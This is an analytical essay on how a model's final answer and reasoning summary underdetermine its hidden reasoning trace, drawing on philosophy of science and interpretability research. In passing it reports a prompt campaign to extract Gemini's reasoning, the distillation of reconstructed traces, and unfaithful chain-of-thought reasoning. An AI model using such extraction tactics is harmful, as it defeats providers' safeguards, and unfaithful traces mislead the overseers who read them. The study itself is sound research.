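# Underdetermination of reasoning traces by answers and summaries

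## What reasoning models hide, what they show, and what a reconstruction is

A reasoning model is a language model that writes working text before it gives an answer. On a mathematics problem, the model may restate the question, start on one method, switch to another and check the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to some of the best-known reasoning models, hide the working text. Their users see the answer and, often only on request, a short summary of the working.

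In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to generate a long reasoning trace from a question, an answer and a summary. The generated trace looks real, but it may differ from what the original model wrote, because many courses of reasoning may lead to the same answer and the same summary. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several accounts that cannot all be true.

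### Terms

"Reasoning" here can refer to several things that may differ from one another. The *computation* is what happens in the model's activations, the numbers that the layers of the network pass to one another, as it produces text. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, with a fresh pass through the layers for each token. People who have a copy of the model can measure the activations and try to interpret them, but customers who use it through a provider's API, the interface by which other software calls the model, cannot.

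The *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought, is the full text the model writes before its answer. It is ordinary text, so a person can read it if the provider allows. Traces ramble, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes them as including trying approaches and abandoning "paths that do not hold up". They can also be long. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Reasoning models*, from the period of GPT-5.5, gives a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

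A model's trace and its computation are different things, though they depend on each other because every token of the trace becomes input to later computation. A model can reach a conclusion in its activations without writing it down, and some of the steps it does write may make no difference to the answer. How far the trace and the computation diverge in the newest systems is in dispute. According to Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does more of its thinking where people cannot follow it. TNW (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "confused reporting" on the subject.

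The *answer* is the text the model addresses to the user after the trace. It may be a bare value or a page of worked solution. A worked solution need not follow the order or even the method of the trace, though the two are easy to confuse.

The *reasoning summary* is the short text about the trace that a provider shows in place of it. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the output of a function that compresses the trace into a much shorter text. For GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, they found that the median non-empty summary was about 592 tokens long and the median compression was about 4.2 to 1. These summaries are fairly generous but still leave out most of the text.

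A *reconstruction* is a trace that a person or, more often, another model writes afterwards from the question, the answer and any summary. Unlike the original model, the writer knows the answer from the start. The reconstruction may differ from the real trace, and even an exact copy of the real trace might not accurately describe the computation in the model's activations.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

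OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models, and its API returns a summary only if the developer sets a parameter asking for one. A code sample from Vercel, a company that resells access to models, uses this option to request a summary from GPT-6 Astra, the current flagship. A "summarizer" writes the text and comes in a concise and a detailed version, depending on the model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes the summarizer as a model that also blocks harmful content. A gap in an OpenAI summary may therefore come from compression or from the filter, and a reader using the summary as evidence has no obvious way to tell which.

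OpenAI's guide includes a sample reasoning summary for the question of what the capital of France is. The answer is one sentence long, but the summary spends several sentences, in the first person, on keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. It describes aims and attitudes, and there were hardly any steps to report.

Anthropic's rule is the plainest of the three, since no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. The API delivers reasoning in "thinking blocks", and any text in them is a summary written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. Anthropic says the summary preserves the "key ideas", but that description doesn't cover the rest of the reasoning. By default, its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, don't return a summary either. The developer gets an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they can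 pass back in the next request but can't read. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may not help, because on several of these models the request can trigger a refusal that the API labels "reasoning_extraction".

Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. According to an earlier edition of its *Extended thinking* documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries.

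Google's Gemini models return only the final output by default, but developers can turn on "thought summaries", which Google describes as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". It is less clear than in the other two cases who or what writes these summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the thinking models themselves "output summaries" and mentions no separate summarizer, though the wording may just be loose. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a later Japanese edition that covers the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, describes the same arrangement.

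Developers can still learn roughly how long the hidden trace was, because all three companies charge for its full length. In a sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens that the developer never sees. Google reports a separate count of thought tokens. A high count on an easy question suggests that the model did something besides produce the answer directly, but the developer can't tell from the count what that was.

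Open models are the exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, expose the raw trace, but OpenAI tells the people who deploy them to keep it from end users and show a summary instead.

### The stated reasons for hiding traces

The frankest explanation for hiding reasoning traces is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It says that a hidden trace may contain "unaligned content", such as reasoning about possible answers that would break the company's policies, and that there are also "competitive reasons". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives only safety as a reason. The note on gpt-oss gives a more practical reason, that a raw trace could reveal instructions the developer gave the model in confidence.

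Anthropic gives its reason as "preventing misuse" but does not specify the misuse in that passage. The refusal label suggests that it includes copying.

Google's reasons for withholding the full thoughts have to be pieced together, because its developer guide gives none. When developers protested at the removal of raw thoughts from view, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) treats the traces as property to protect, and describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to write out its full reasoning. The fear is distillation, which means training a student model on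 the output of a teacher model.

### Why anyone reconstructs a trace

Distillation is also the best-documented motive for reconstruction. A student usually learns far more from a teacher's worked steps than from its final answers, so plausible substitutes are useful when the real steps are unavailable. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that the synthetic traces must be consistent with the visible question, answer and summary, but need not match the teacher's real reasoning as long as the student improves. They also report cases in which a student did better when trained on reconstructions than on the real traces, which can contain dead ends that the reconstructions typically lack.

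Other uses depend much more on whether the reconstruction matches the model's actual reasoning. A user may want to know why a model recommended against a loan, and a developer may want to find out why a system failed. Google advises developers to read thought summaries to "understand failures", and the developers in VentureBeat's report complained that summaries left them unable to debug. A reconstruction can mislead them even though it looks like the explanation they are missing. An investigator who reads in it that the model misread a date on the third line, and then repairs the handling of dates, has wasted the effort if the misreading happened only in the reconstruction. A reconstruction can be excellent training material but worthless as evidence of how the model reasoned, and readers can't tell from its style whether it is accurate.

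### One problem, three routes

A small example from Zhang and colleagues, used throughout, is to find the real number k for which the vectors ka + b and a − 3b are parallel, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). The answer is k = −1/3, and there are at least three ways to reach it.

*Equal ratios of components.* The two vectors are ka + b = (k − 3, 2k + 2) and a − 3b = (10, −4). If they are parallel, their components have the same ratio, so (k − 3)/10 = (2k + 2)/(−4). Multiplying out gives −4k + 12 = 20k + 20, so −24k = 8 and k = −1/3.

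*A zero cross product.* In the plane, the vectors (p, q) and (r, s) are parallel exactly when ps − qr = 0. Here, (k − 3)(−4) − (2k + 2)(10) = 0, which simplifies to −24k − 8 = 0, so again k = −1/3.

*Comparing coefficients.* If ka + b is parallel to a − 3b, then ka + b = t(a − 3b) = ta − 3tb for some number t. Neither a nor b is a multiple of the other, so a given vector can be written as a combination of them in only one way. The coefficients on the two sides must therefore match, so k = t and 1 = −3t, which gives t = −1/3 and k = −1/3. This route uses the components only to check that a and b are independent.

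The ratio route and the cross-product route lead to the same linear equation after a line or two, so one could fairly call them one method in two notations. Comparing coefficients uses different algebra from the start. The number of routes depends on how finely one distinguishes them, and so does whether a reconstruction got the route right.

The routes also allow different mistakes. The first component of a − 3b is 1 − 3·(−3) = 10. Dropping a minus sign gives 1 − 9 = −8, and the ratio route then yields k = −7/3. A trace could contain that slip, a check that exposes it and a correction, and still end in the same −1/3 as a trace with no slip. A trace that compared coefficients could not contain this slip, because that route doesn't involve calculating a − 3b. A reader who sees only "k = −1/3" cannot tell which route the model took, whether it corrected a sign error, or whether it began on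 a different route and gave up.

The published example provides more evidence than that. The summary from GPT-5.4 mini lists a plan to compute the two vectors, set up a "proportional relationship" and solve the resulting equations, though it garbles the first step into computing "k as a + b". The visible answer is a worked solution using equal ratios. Both suggest that the trace used ratios too, which is probably the best guess. It is still a guess, because the model could have found k by comparing coefficients and then written up the solution with ratios as the more familiar presentation.

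The reconstruction adds much that is in neither the summary nor the answer. It opens with "Okay, let's see" and writes the condition as ka + b = λ(a − 3b). Both the ratio route and the comparison of coefficients can start from this equation. Near the end, the text says "Wait" and raises the possibility of other solutions before concluding with −1/3. Neither the summary nor the answer shows this doubt. GPT-5.4 mini's hidden trace may contain a similar passage, but an outside reader cannot see the trace to check.

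What can someone who has only the question, the answer and the summary establish about the reasoning trace, and in how much detail? At what point does a reconstruction become only one of many that would fit?

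## The argument that answers and summaries underdetermine the reasoning

The argument from underdetermination applies even to a writer who makes the best possible use of the question, the answer and the summary. It does not depend on ordinary causes of a wrong reconstruction, such as a badly trained model or a garbled summary. The argument has five steps, in which a "run" means one pass of the model from a question to an answer.

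1. Different reasoning traces can lead to the same answer and the same summary.
2. The writer of the reconstruction sees only the question, the answer and the summary, and otherwise has only general knowledge of how such models reason.
3. Two runs with identical visible output therefore get the same reconstruction or, if the writer makes random choices, the same probability of each possible reconstruction.
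4. Where the two runs differ, the reconstruction cannot be right about both, except by chance.
5. The writer's choice of detail therefore comes from prior expectations and not from the run.

The argument rests on two factual claims, one about what traces can share and one about what the writer sees, and either could be false. The rest is meant to follow from them and mostly does, but the terms "by chance" and "prior expectations" need to be more precise.

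### Why identical output gets identical reconstructions

A writer sees the question q, the answer a and the summary s, and produces a reconstruction r of the hidden trace t. The writer's general knowledge is fixed before the run (a reconstruction model has it in its trained weights), so it is the same for every run. If the writer makes no random choices, r depends only on what the writer sees, so r = f(q, a, s). Two runs with the same q, a and s therefore get the same r, however much their traces differ.

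Language models usually do make random choices as they write. In that case r = f(q, a, s, u), where u stands for random draws that have nothing to do with the hidden trace. Then, for every possible r,

P(r | q, a, s, t) = P(r | q, a, s).

The trace t is not an input to f, so both runs get the same distribution of reconstructions. The proof assumes only that nothing about the trace reaches the writer except through the answer and the summary. A larger reconstruction model or a better prompt changes f, but t is still not an input.

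The task in the vector problem was to find the k for which ka + b and a − 3b are parallel, with a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). If the user asks for the value alone, two different runs can give the same answer. In run A, the model reads the question correctly, calculates a − 3b = (10, −4), sets the ratios of the components equal and gets k = −1/3. In run B, it misses a minus sign and takes b to be (3, 2) throughout. It calculates a − 3b = (−8, −4) and ka + b = (k + 3, 2k + 2), sets the ratios equal and also gets k = −1/3. Comparing coefficients gives −1/3 for any a and b that are not multiples of each other, so the error in run B does not change the answer, and nothing in the problem exposes it.

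Suppose also that both summaries report the same plan, which is to calculate the two vectors, set up a proportion and solve for k. Whoever writes the reconstruction then has the same material for both runs. Let p be the probability that the reconstruction gives the first component of b as −3, and p′ the probability that it gives 3. These are the writer's chances of being right about the two runs, and because the reconstruction can't give both values, p + p′ ≤ 1. A writer who is nearly always right about runs like A must therefore be nearly always wrong about runs like B. A writer who tosses a coin will sometimes match either run, but only by chance, in the sense that the match has no connection with what the model did.

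### Whether such runs occur

A counting argument gives some support to the claim that different traces share their output. At the median length and compression that Zhang and colleagues measured, a 592-token summary represents a trace of roughly 2,500 tokens. There are far more possible texts of 2,500 tokens than of 592, so many possible traces must share a summary. The same argument applies to the answer and summary together whenever their combined length is shorter than the trace.

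Most of those possible texts are gibberish that no model would write. Traces also repeat themselves, so a text a quarter as long as a rambling trace might keep every step. The count therefore proves that some traces produce the same answer and summary, but not that two likely traces do, or that they differ in anything a reader would care about.

Runs A and B are better evidence, since a model might plausibly write either. But they share a summary and an answer only because the summary is vague and the answer is short. A summary that included the coordinates would distinguish them, and a full worked solution probably would too. The useful question is therefore whether a particular piece of visible output determines a particular detail of the trace, and it makes little sense to ask whether summaries underdetermine traces in general.

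The claim about what the writer sees is partly a stipulation. A customer may also know how many hidden tokens the provider charged for. The proof still holds if this count is added to the question, answer and summary, though fewer pairs of runs will then match on everything visible. Runs A and B might well be of similar length. The claim fails if the writer gets the trace another way. For instance, if a model wrote out the encrypted reasoning that Anthropic lets developers pass back to it, the result would be a leaked copy, not a reconstruction.

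### Duhem, Quine and Laudan

Philosophers of science have argued over this pattern for more than a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but may have bought, for example, one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The number of apples must also be even, because any number of oranges costs an even number of dollars. Evidence that doesn't determine the whole purchase can therefore still determine some facts about it. Similarly, if every trace compatible with a given answer and summary has some feature, a reconstruction can get that feature right for every run.

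In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need a whole group of other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. A failed prediction shows that something in the group is false, but not which assumption. For example, the theory that light consists of particles implied that light would travel faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment found the reverse. Duhem held that this refuted the whole system of assumptions around the particle theory, and that physicists could have built another particle optics that agreed with the result. An investigator who has a wrong answer and no trace is in much the same position, knowing that the reasoning went wrong but not where.

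W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he pictured a person's beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges, so that anyone can keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others. A person who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and sees none can give up the belief, decide that this is some other street, or even decide that they are hallucinating.

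The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Duhem's difficulty "holist" underdetermination and distinguishes it from the "contrastive" kind, in which rival theories all fit the same evidence. Reconstructing a reasoning trace is mainly a contrastive case, where the question, answer and summary are the evidence and the traces compatible with them are the rivals.

Larry Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that people have made far too much of underdetermination. He accepts that for any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many conflicting theories logically entail it. He calls this an extraordinarily weak result because it concerns only deduction, not how well the evidence supports each theory. The conclusion that evidence can't guide the choice of theory requires what he calls the egalitarian thesis, that every theory is as well supported as any of its rivals. He thinks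 that Quine's 1951 essay depends on this thesis and offers no good argument for it. The Encyclopedia reads Quine more charitably, as agreeing that dismissing contrary evidence as hallucination would usually be ridiculous. Laudan also describes a thesis weaker than the egalitarian one, which he calls nonuniqueness, that every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well. He regards it as possibly true and mostly harmless.

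His objection carries over to traces by way of Bayes' rule. For two traces t₁ and t₂,

P(t₁ | q, a, s) / P(t₂ | q, a, s) = [P(t₁ | q) / P(t₂ | q)] × [P(a, s | q, t₁) / P(a, s | q, t₂)].

The last factor compares how likely each trace was to lead to the visible output. If both were equally likely to produce it, the factor is 1 and the traces keep their prior odds. One trace may therefore be hundreds of times more probable than the other even though both fit the evidence perfectly. Laudan makes the same point about scientific theories that start with different probabilities but share all their confirming instances.

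Suppose, to have a number, that the misreading in run B occurs in one out of every 500 runs with this visible output. A writer who always puts −3 is then right 499 times in 500. More generally, let a share w of the runs with some visible output have one version of a detail and let the rest have another. A writer who gives those versions with probabilities p and p′ is right with overall probability

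wp + (1 − w)p′ ≤ max(w, 1 − w).

Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the frequency of the more common version. When w is 0.998, underdetermination reduces accuracy very little on average, but when w is 0.5, the reconstruction is no better than a coin toss on that detail.

This concedes a lot, because getting from "several traces fit" to "the reconstruction is worthless" requires something like the egalitarian thesis, which is false for traces. But the average doesn't show where the errors fall. The writer who always puts −3 is wrong about every run that contains the misreading, and those are the runs an investigator is looking for. Matching the true frequencies would not help, because a writer who put 3 once in 500 times would nearly always attach the misreading to a run that never had it.

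### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists had a version of this dispute in the 1970s, about what happens when people picture things in their heads. One side held that the mind stores images in something like pictures, and the other that it stores them as abstract propositions, the same format it uses for what people read and hear. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not show which side was right. He had earlier argued for propositions, so his criticism was partly of his own work.

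His starting point is that a theory of representation predicts nothing until someone adds the processes that use the representation. Experiments test the pair. Take a theory in which a process E encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D turns the outcome into a response. Now take a second kind of representation, and a one-to-one mapping f that translates the first kind into the second and has a computable inverse, f⁻¹. A rival theory can then use these processes:

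E\* = fE, T\* = fTf⁻¹, D\* = Df⁻¹.

Applying the rival's steps in order gives D\*T\*E\*(S) = Df⁻¹fTf⁻¹fE(S) = DTE(S). The translations f and f⁻¹ cancel, so the response is the same. Because the rival's internal steps match the original's, it can also reproduce the reaction times if each step takes as long as its counterpart.

Anderson's worked example is an experiment by Cooper and Shepard in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. Under a picture theory, the mind could store the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turn the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compare it with a stored grid. Under a propositional theory, the mind could store a list of lines, lengths and angles, with one entry for the tilt of the whole letter, and change that entry in equally small steps. Both theories predict the same judgments at the same speeds. Anderson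 concluded that, without decisive physiological data, nobody could establish whether the representation was pictorial or propositional. He thought parsimony or efficiency might show whether there were one or two codes, but he doubted even that.

Anderson's argument drew hostile replies. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported his conclusions. The fallacies he listed included the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. He also denied that a propositional theory becomes equally credible merely because someone can adjust it to fit data that favoured images. Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979 and returned to the subject in a later talk, *Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988). He distinguished theories that agree only on inputs and outputs, which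 he called weakly equivalent, from theories that also agree on how the system gets from one to the other. He said psychologists will rightly prefer a theory that derives a reaction time from the number of operations performed over one that computes it from an equation. He also objected to concluding that there is nothing to find out just because nobody can test the question now. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

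Much of this criticism doesn't affect the argument about traces, because that argument requires far less. Anderson needed rivals that would agree on all observable behaviour, whereas two traces need only agree on one answer and one summary on one occasion, as runs A and B do without any mathematical contrivance. Pylyshyn's complaint about testability is also easy to answer, because there is a fact about which trace the model wrote, and the provider has the text for at least some time. Outsiders don't know which trace it was because the provider withholds the text, which it could choose to release.

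### Further evidence, and differences that do not matter

In Laudan's best example of real underdetermination, astronomers have only the directions in which the planets appear, and their only rule is to fit those observations. Whatever supports Copernicus's system then also supports Ptolemy's. Other kinds of evidence break the tie. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the tie is transient, because it depends on the evidence people have at the time.

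Runs A and B can be told apart in the same way, by changing the question. If it asks for the k that makes the two vectors perpendicular, the answer depends on the coordinates, so the correct reading of b gives k = 19 and the misreading gives k = −2. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, in effect recommend this approach to researchers who study the mechanisms inside neural networks. These researchers often observe that a task has many possible algorithms, so success at it doesn't show which one a model uses. Williams and colleagues agree, but they warn against giving up on behaviour for that reason, since unusual cases and patterns of failure can point to a particular algorithm. For reconstruction, however, the perpendicular question is limited because it needs a new run. An answer of −2 would suggest that the model tends to misread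 b, but it wouldn't prove that the model misread b the first time.

Another reply is that apparently competing theories may be one theory in different formulations. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) examine this view in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*. They adapt an argument from the philosopher John Norton that would make it the default response in every case. This reply is plausible for the ratio and cross-product routes to the vector problem, and obviously right for two traces that differ only by a comma.

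Two traces that express the same mathematics in different words are still different texts, so one can claim at most that the difference doesn't matter for some purpose. Someone training a student model on vector problems, for example, may not care which route the teacher took. But the difference between run A and run B matters a great deal when checking whether a system reads minus signs correctly, even though both runs use the same method and reach the same answer.

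### Where the extra detail comes from

The last step of the argument says that the detail comes from prior expectations and not from the run. Critics of underdetermination particularly dislike a similar move, which goes from showing that the evidence doesn't settle a question to claiming what does. Mary Hesse argued that logic and data don't determine which theory scientists accept, and that it was a short step from there to explaining the criteria they use by social factors. Laudan objected that a thesis about logical relations between statements implies nothing about what causes scientists to believe them. Norton (2003) calls this the "gap argument", and complains that it guarantees certain factors a place in science before anyone has studied whether they have one.

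The inference is stronger for reconstruction, because the inputs are known. Everything in r comes from the question, the answer, the summary, the random draws and the writer's own function f. If the visible text leaves a detail open, only f and the draws can supply it. Calling these "prior expectations" is slightly flattering, because some of what f contributes may be well-founded knowledge of how models reason, but some may be a habit of style. The "Wait" near the end of the reconstruction that Zhang and colleagues published could be either, or an accident of sampling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar situation in attempts to explain networks from the inside. It argues that when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, the choice among them rests on "arbitrary inductive biases", meaning leanings built into the method, and that researchers rarely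 validate these.

The argument also doesn't justify treating a detail as probably wrong just because it comes from expectation. Pylyshyn gives a good counterexample from vision. Indefinitely many three-dimensional arrangements of objects could produce the same flat image, so the image underdetermines the scene. Yet people usually see a single scene, and it is usually the right one. The visual system works as though it assumed, for instance, that light comes from above and that surfaces mostly change distance gradually. These assumptions don't come from the image, but they work because they are true of most places where people look at things. Where they are false, people can misperceive.

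A reconstruction model could in principle be as reliable as a person's sense of where the next stair is, if its predictions matched the way the hidden model reasons. But a person who misjudges a stair soon finds out, whereas the writer of a reconstruction seldom sees the hidden trace. The argument's last step is therefore safer if it claims only that the run does not supply the details on which compatible traces differ, and that those details are only as trustworthy as the writer's knowledge of similar runs.

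### Unfaithfulness, rationalisation and randomness

Three other claims about reasoning models sound similar, and people can easily slide between them and underdetermination.

A trace is *unfaithful* if it misrepresents the model's computation. In run A, the model's activations might have settled on −1/3 before it wrote down any ratios, perhaps because its training data contained a similar exercise. The written steps would then be unfaithful even if the provider published every word of them. A faithful trace, in turn, may still be impossible to recover from its summary. Underdetermination makes it uncertain whether a reconstruction matches the trace, and even a matching reconstruction would misrepresent the computation if the trace were unfaithful.

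*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that chain-of-thought explanations are often unfaithful and that many plausible stories can rationalise the same behaviour afterwards. Calling an explanation a rationalisation is a further criticism, about how it was produced. A person rationalises by reaching a conclusion in one way and then composing different reasons to justify it. Reconstructions invite the same suspicion because their writers also work back from the answer to reasons. But underdetermination doesn't depend on any wish to justify the answer. An impartial statistician who listed every compatible trace with its correct probability would not be rationalising, but still couldn't tell run A from run B.

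Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce run A on one occasion and run B on another. Underdetermination doesn't depend on this randomness, because it concerns inferring the trace from the visible output. If a model always wrote the same trace for the vector problem, an outsider would be just as unsure whether that trace contained the misreading. Randomness does affect how much someone can learn by running the model again. Rerunning a perfectly repeatable model with the trace visible would recover the original text, whereas a model that samples its tokens may write a different trace the next time.

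## Different computations that give the same answer

Runs A and B are invented examples of how two reasoning traces could share an answer and a summary. We need evidence to know whether trained models really reach the same answer in different ways. The clearest evidence comes from networks far smaller than any commercial model, because researchers can record everything that happens inside them and sometimes test every candidate explanation. The evidence on large reasoning models is less complete.

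### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, in which the count returns to 0 when it reaches 59. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

Both main networks they studied stored each number as a point on a circle. With 12 numbers, the number n lies at 30n degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The networks then used the two points differently.

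One network used the *Clock*, a method that Nanda and colleagues had already discovered. The Clock adds the two angles. Here 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same position on the circle as 30°, where 1 sits. To add angles this way, the network must multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, which its attention mechanism can do.

The other network had no learned attention and used a method that Zhong and colleagues named the *Pizza*, which averages the two points. The point for 10 is (0.5, −0.87) and the point for 3 is (0, 1), so the midpoint is about (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is again the position of 1. The numbers 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lie at 150° and 240°. Their midpoint is at 195°, and doubling gives 390°, which is the same as 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so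 the network only has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

The two methods give the same answers but different scores. A network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. In the Clock, the score of the right answer should not depend on how far apart the two inputs are. In the Pizza, the score shrinks as the midpoint approaches the centre. The midpoint is 0.71 from the centre for 5 + 8 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7, the points are exactly opposite and the midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. The Pizza network used several circles, which reduces this problem because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

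Zhong and colleagues used the scores to tell the networks apart. When they isolated one circle in the network without learned attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who sees only the answer "1" can't make this comparison. Philosophers of science would call this underdetermination transient, because seeing more of the output resolves it.

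McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer modulo 12 must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is on both lists. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into factors like this, but McCracken and colleagues show that each neuron responds to a looser set of numbers, and that a handful of these sets together identify the answer. Their proof assumes that each neuron follows a simple wave pattern, and their experiments on networks of one to four layers support the assumption.

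They may well be right, but the difference between the Clock and the Pizza would still matter to someone trying to predict a network's mistakes. As with the ratio and cross-product routes to the vector problem, whether there is one method or two depends on the level of description. A reader needs to know which level an account of a computation is meant for in order to judge it.

### One network, thousands of explanations

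The Clock and the Pizza ran in different networks, so each network might still have had a single correct explanation. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms that people can understand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether its methods lead to a unique explanation of one network's behaviour, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

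In Méloux and colleagues' main example, a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. A full explanation has to identify the logic gates the network uses to build XOR and the neurons that carry them out. Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual ways to look for such an explanation.

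The circuit-first strategy looks for the relevant part of the network and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible subnetwork, or circuit, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for logic gates that matched its activations. On average a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

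In an example from their appendix, which uses another XOR network, one neuron has several interpretations. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. If the cutoff between "off" and "on" is −0.003, the neuron is off only when both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. If the cutoff is 0.321, the neuron is on only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. A neighbouring neuron behaves in much the same way. XOR is true exactly when NAND is true and NOR is false, so either neuron can be the NAND gate while the other is the NOR gate. The same activations support 24 consistent interpretations of the circuit.

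In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with a formula for XOR and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They test each candidate match with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input, replace the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. A match is perfect if it passes for all 16 pairs of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tested only two formulas on their main example and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

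Therefore, no part of the explanation was unique. Several circuits worked, each circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the network, and each algorithm matched several parts of it.

Differences that don't matter probably inflate the counts. In the appendix network, four formulas passed the test. One is true when at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is true unless the inputs are both 1 or both 0. These are the same statement in different notation, and they match the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. But the search ignored any gate that might be spread over several neurons, which makes the counts too low. Disagreements about which neuron does which job also remain after differences of notation are removed.

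As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that networks that do many things, such as language models, are less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers. They acknowledge that their networks are toy models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

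The XOR network did one set of multiplications and additions, not 45,543 different things. Méloux and colleagues could see every number, but they could not turn those numbers into a unique series of steps using the field's usual tests. Anyone who reads a reconstruction as an account of the computation is also relying on a particular series of steps, with far less evidence for it.

### How far interventions narrow the choice

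If the tests were too weak, stricter criteria or further experiments might leave a single explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a problem of statistical inference. It regards an explanation as an estimate made from data, so the first step is to establish whether the data could single out one explanation even in principle, a property statisticians call identifiability.

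The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. Interpretability methods can go wrong in a similar way. In one test, researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer, but they had no statistically significant advantage over classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights. Méloux and colleagues likewise found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

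*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes two reasons why explanations may not be unique, because they call for different remedies. In underspecification, many models fit the same observations, and it helps to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed, for instance by preferring simple ones. In overdetermination, the network itself contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, and the remedy is to intervene on the network.

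Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to single one out when an output is overdetermined. Suppose two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output is still correct when only one of the nodes is switched off, so either node alone seems to explain it. The smallest explanation therefore includes just one node, but it could be A or B because they are interchangeable.

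If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation that mentions only A. The only explanation left is that both nodes matter, which the preference for simplicity had ruled out. If at least one explanation is exactly right, more tests can only shorten the list of candidates.

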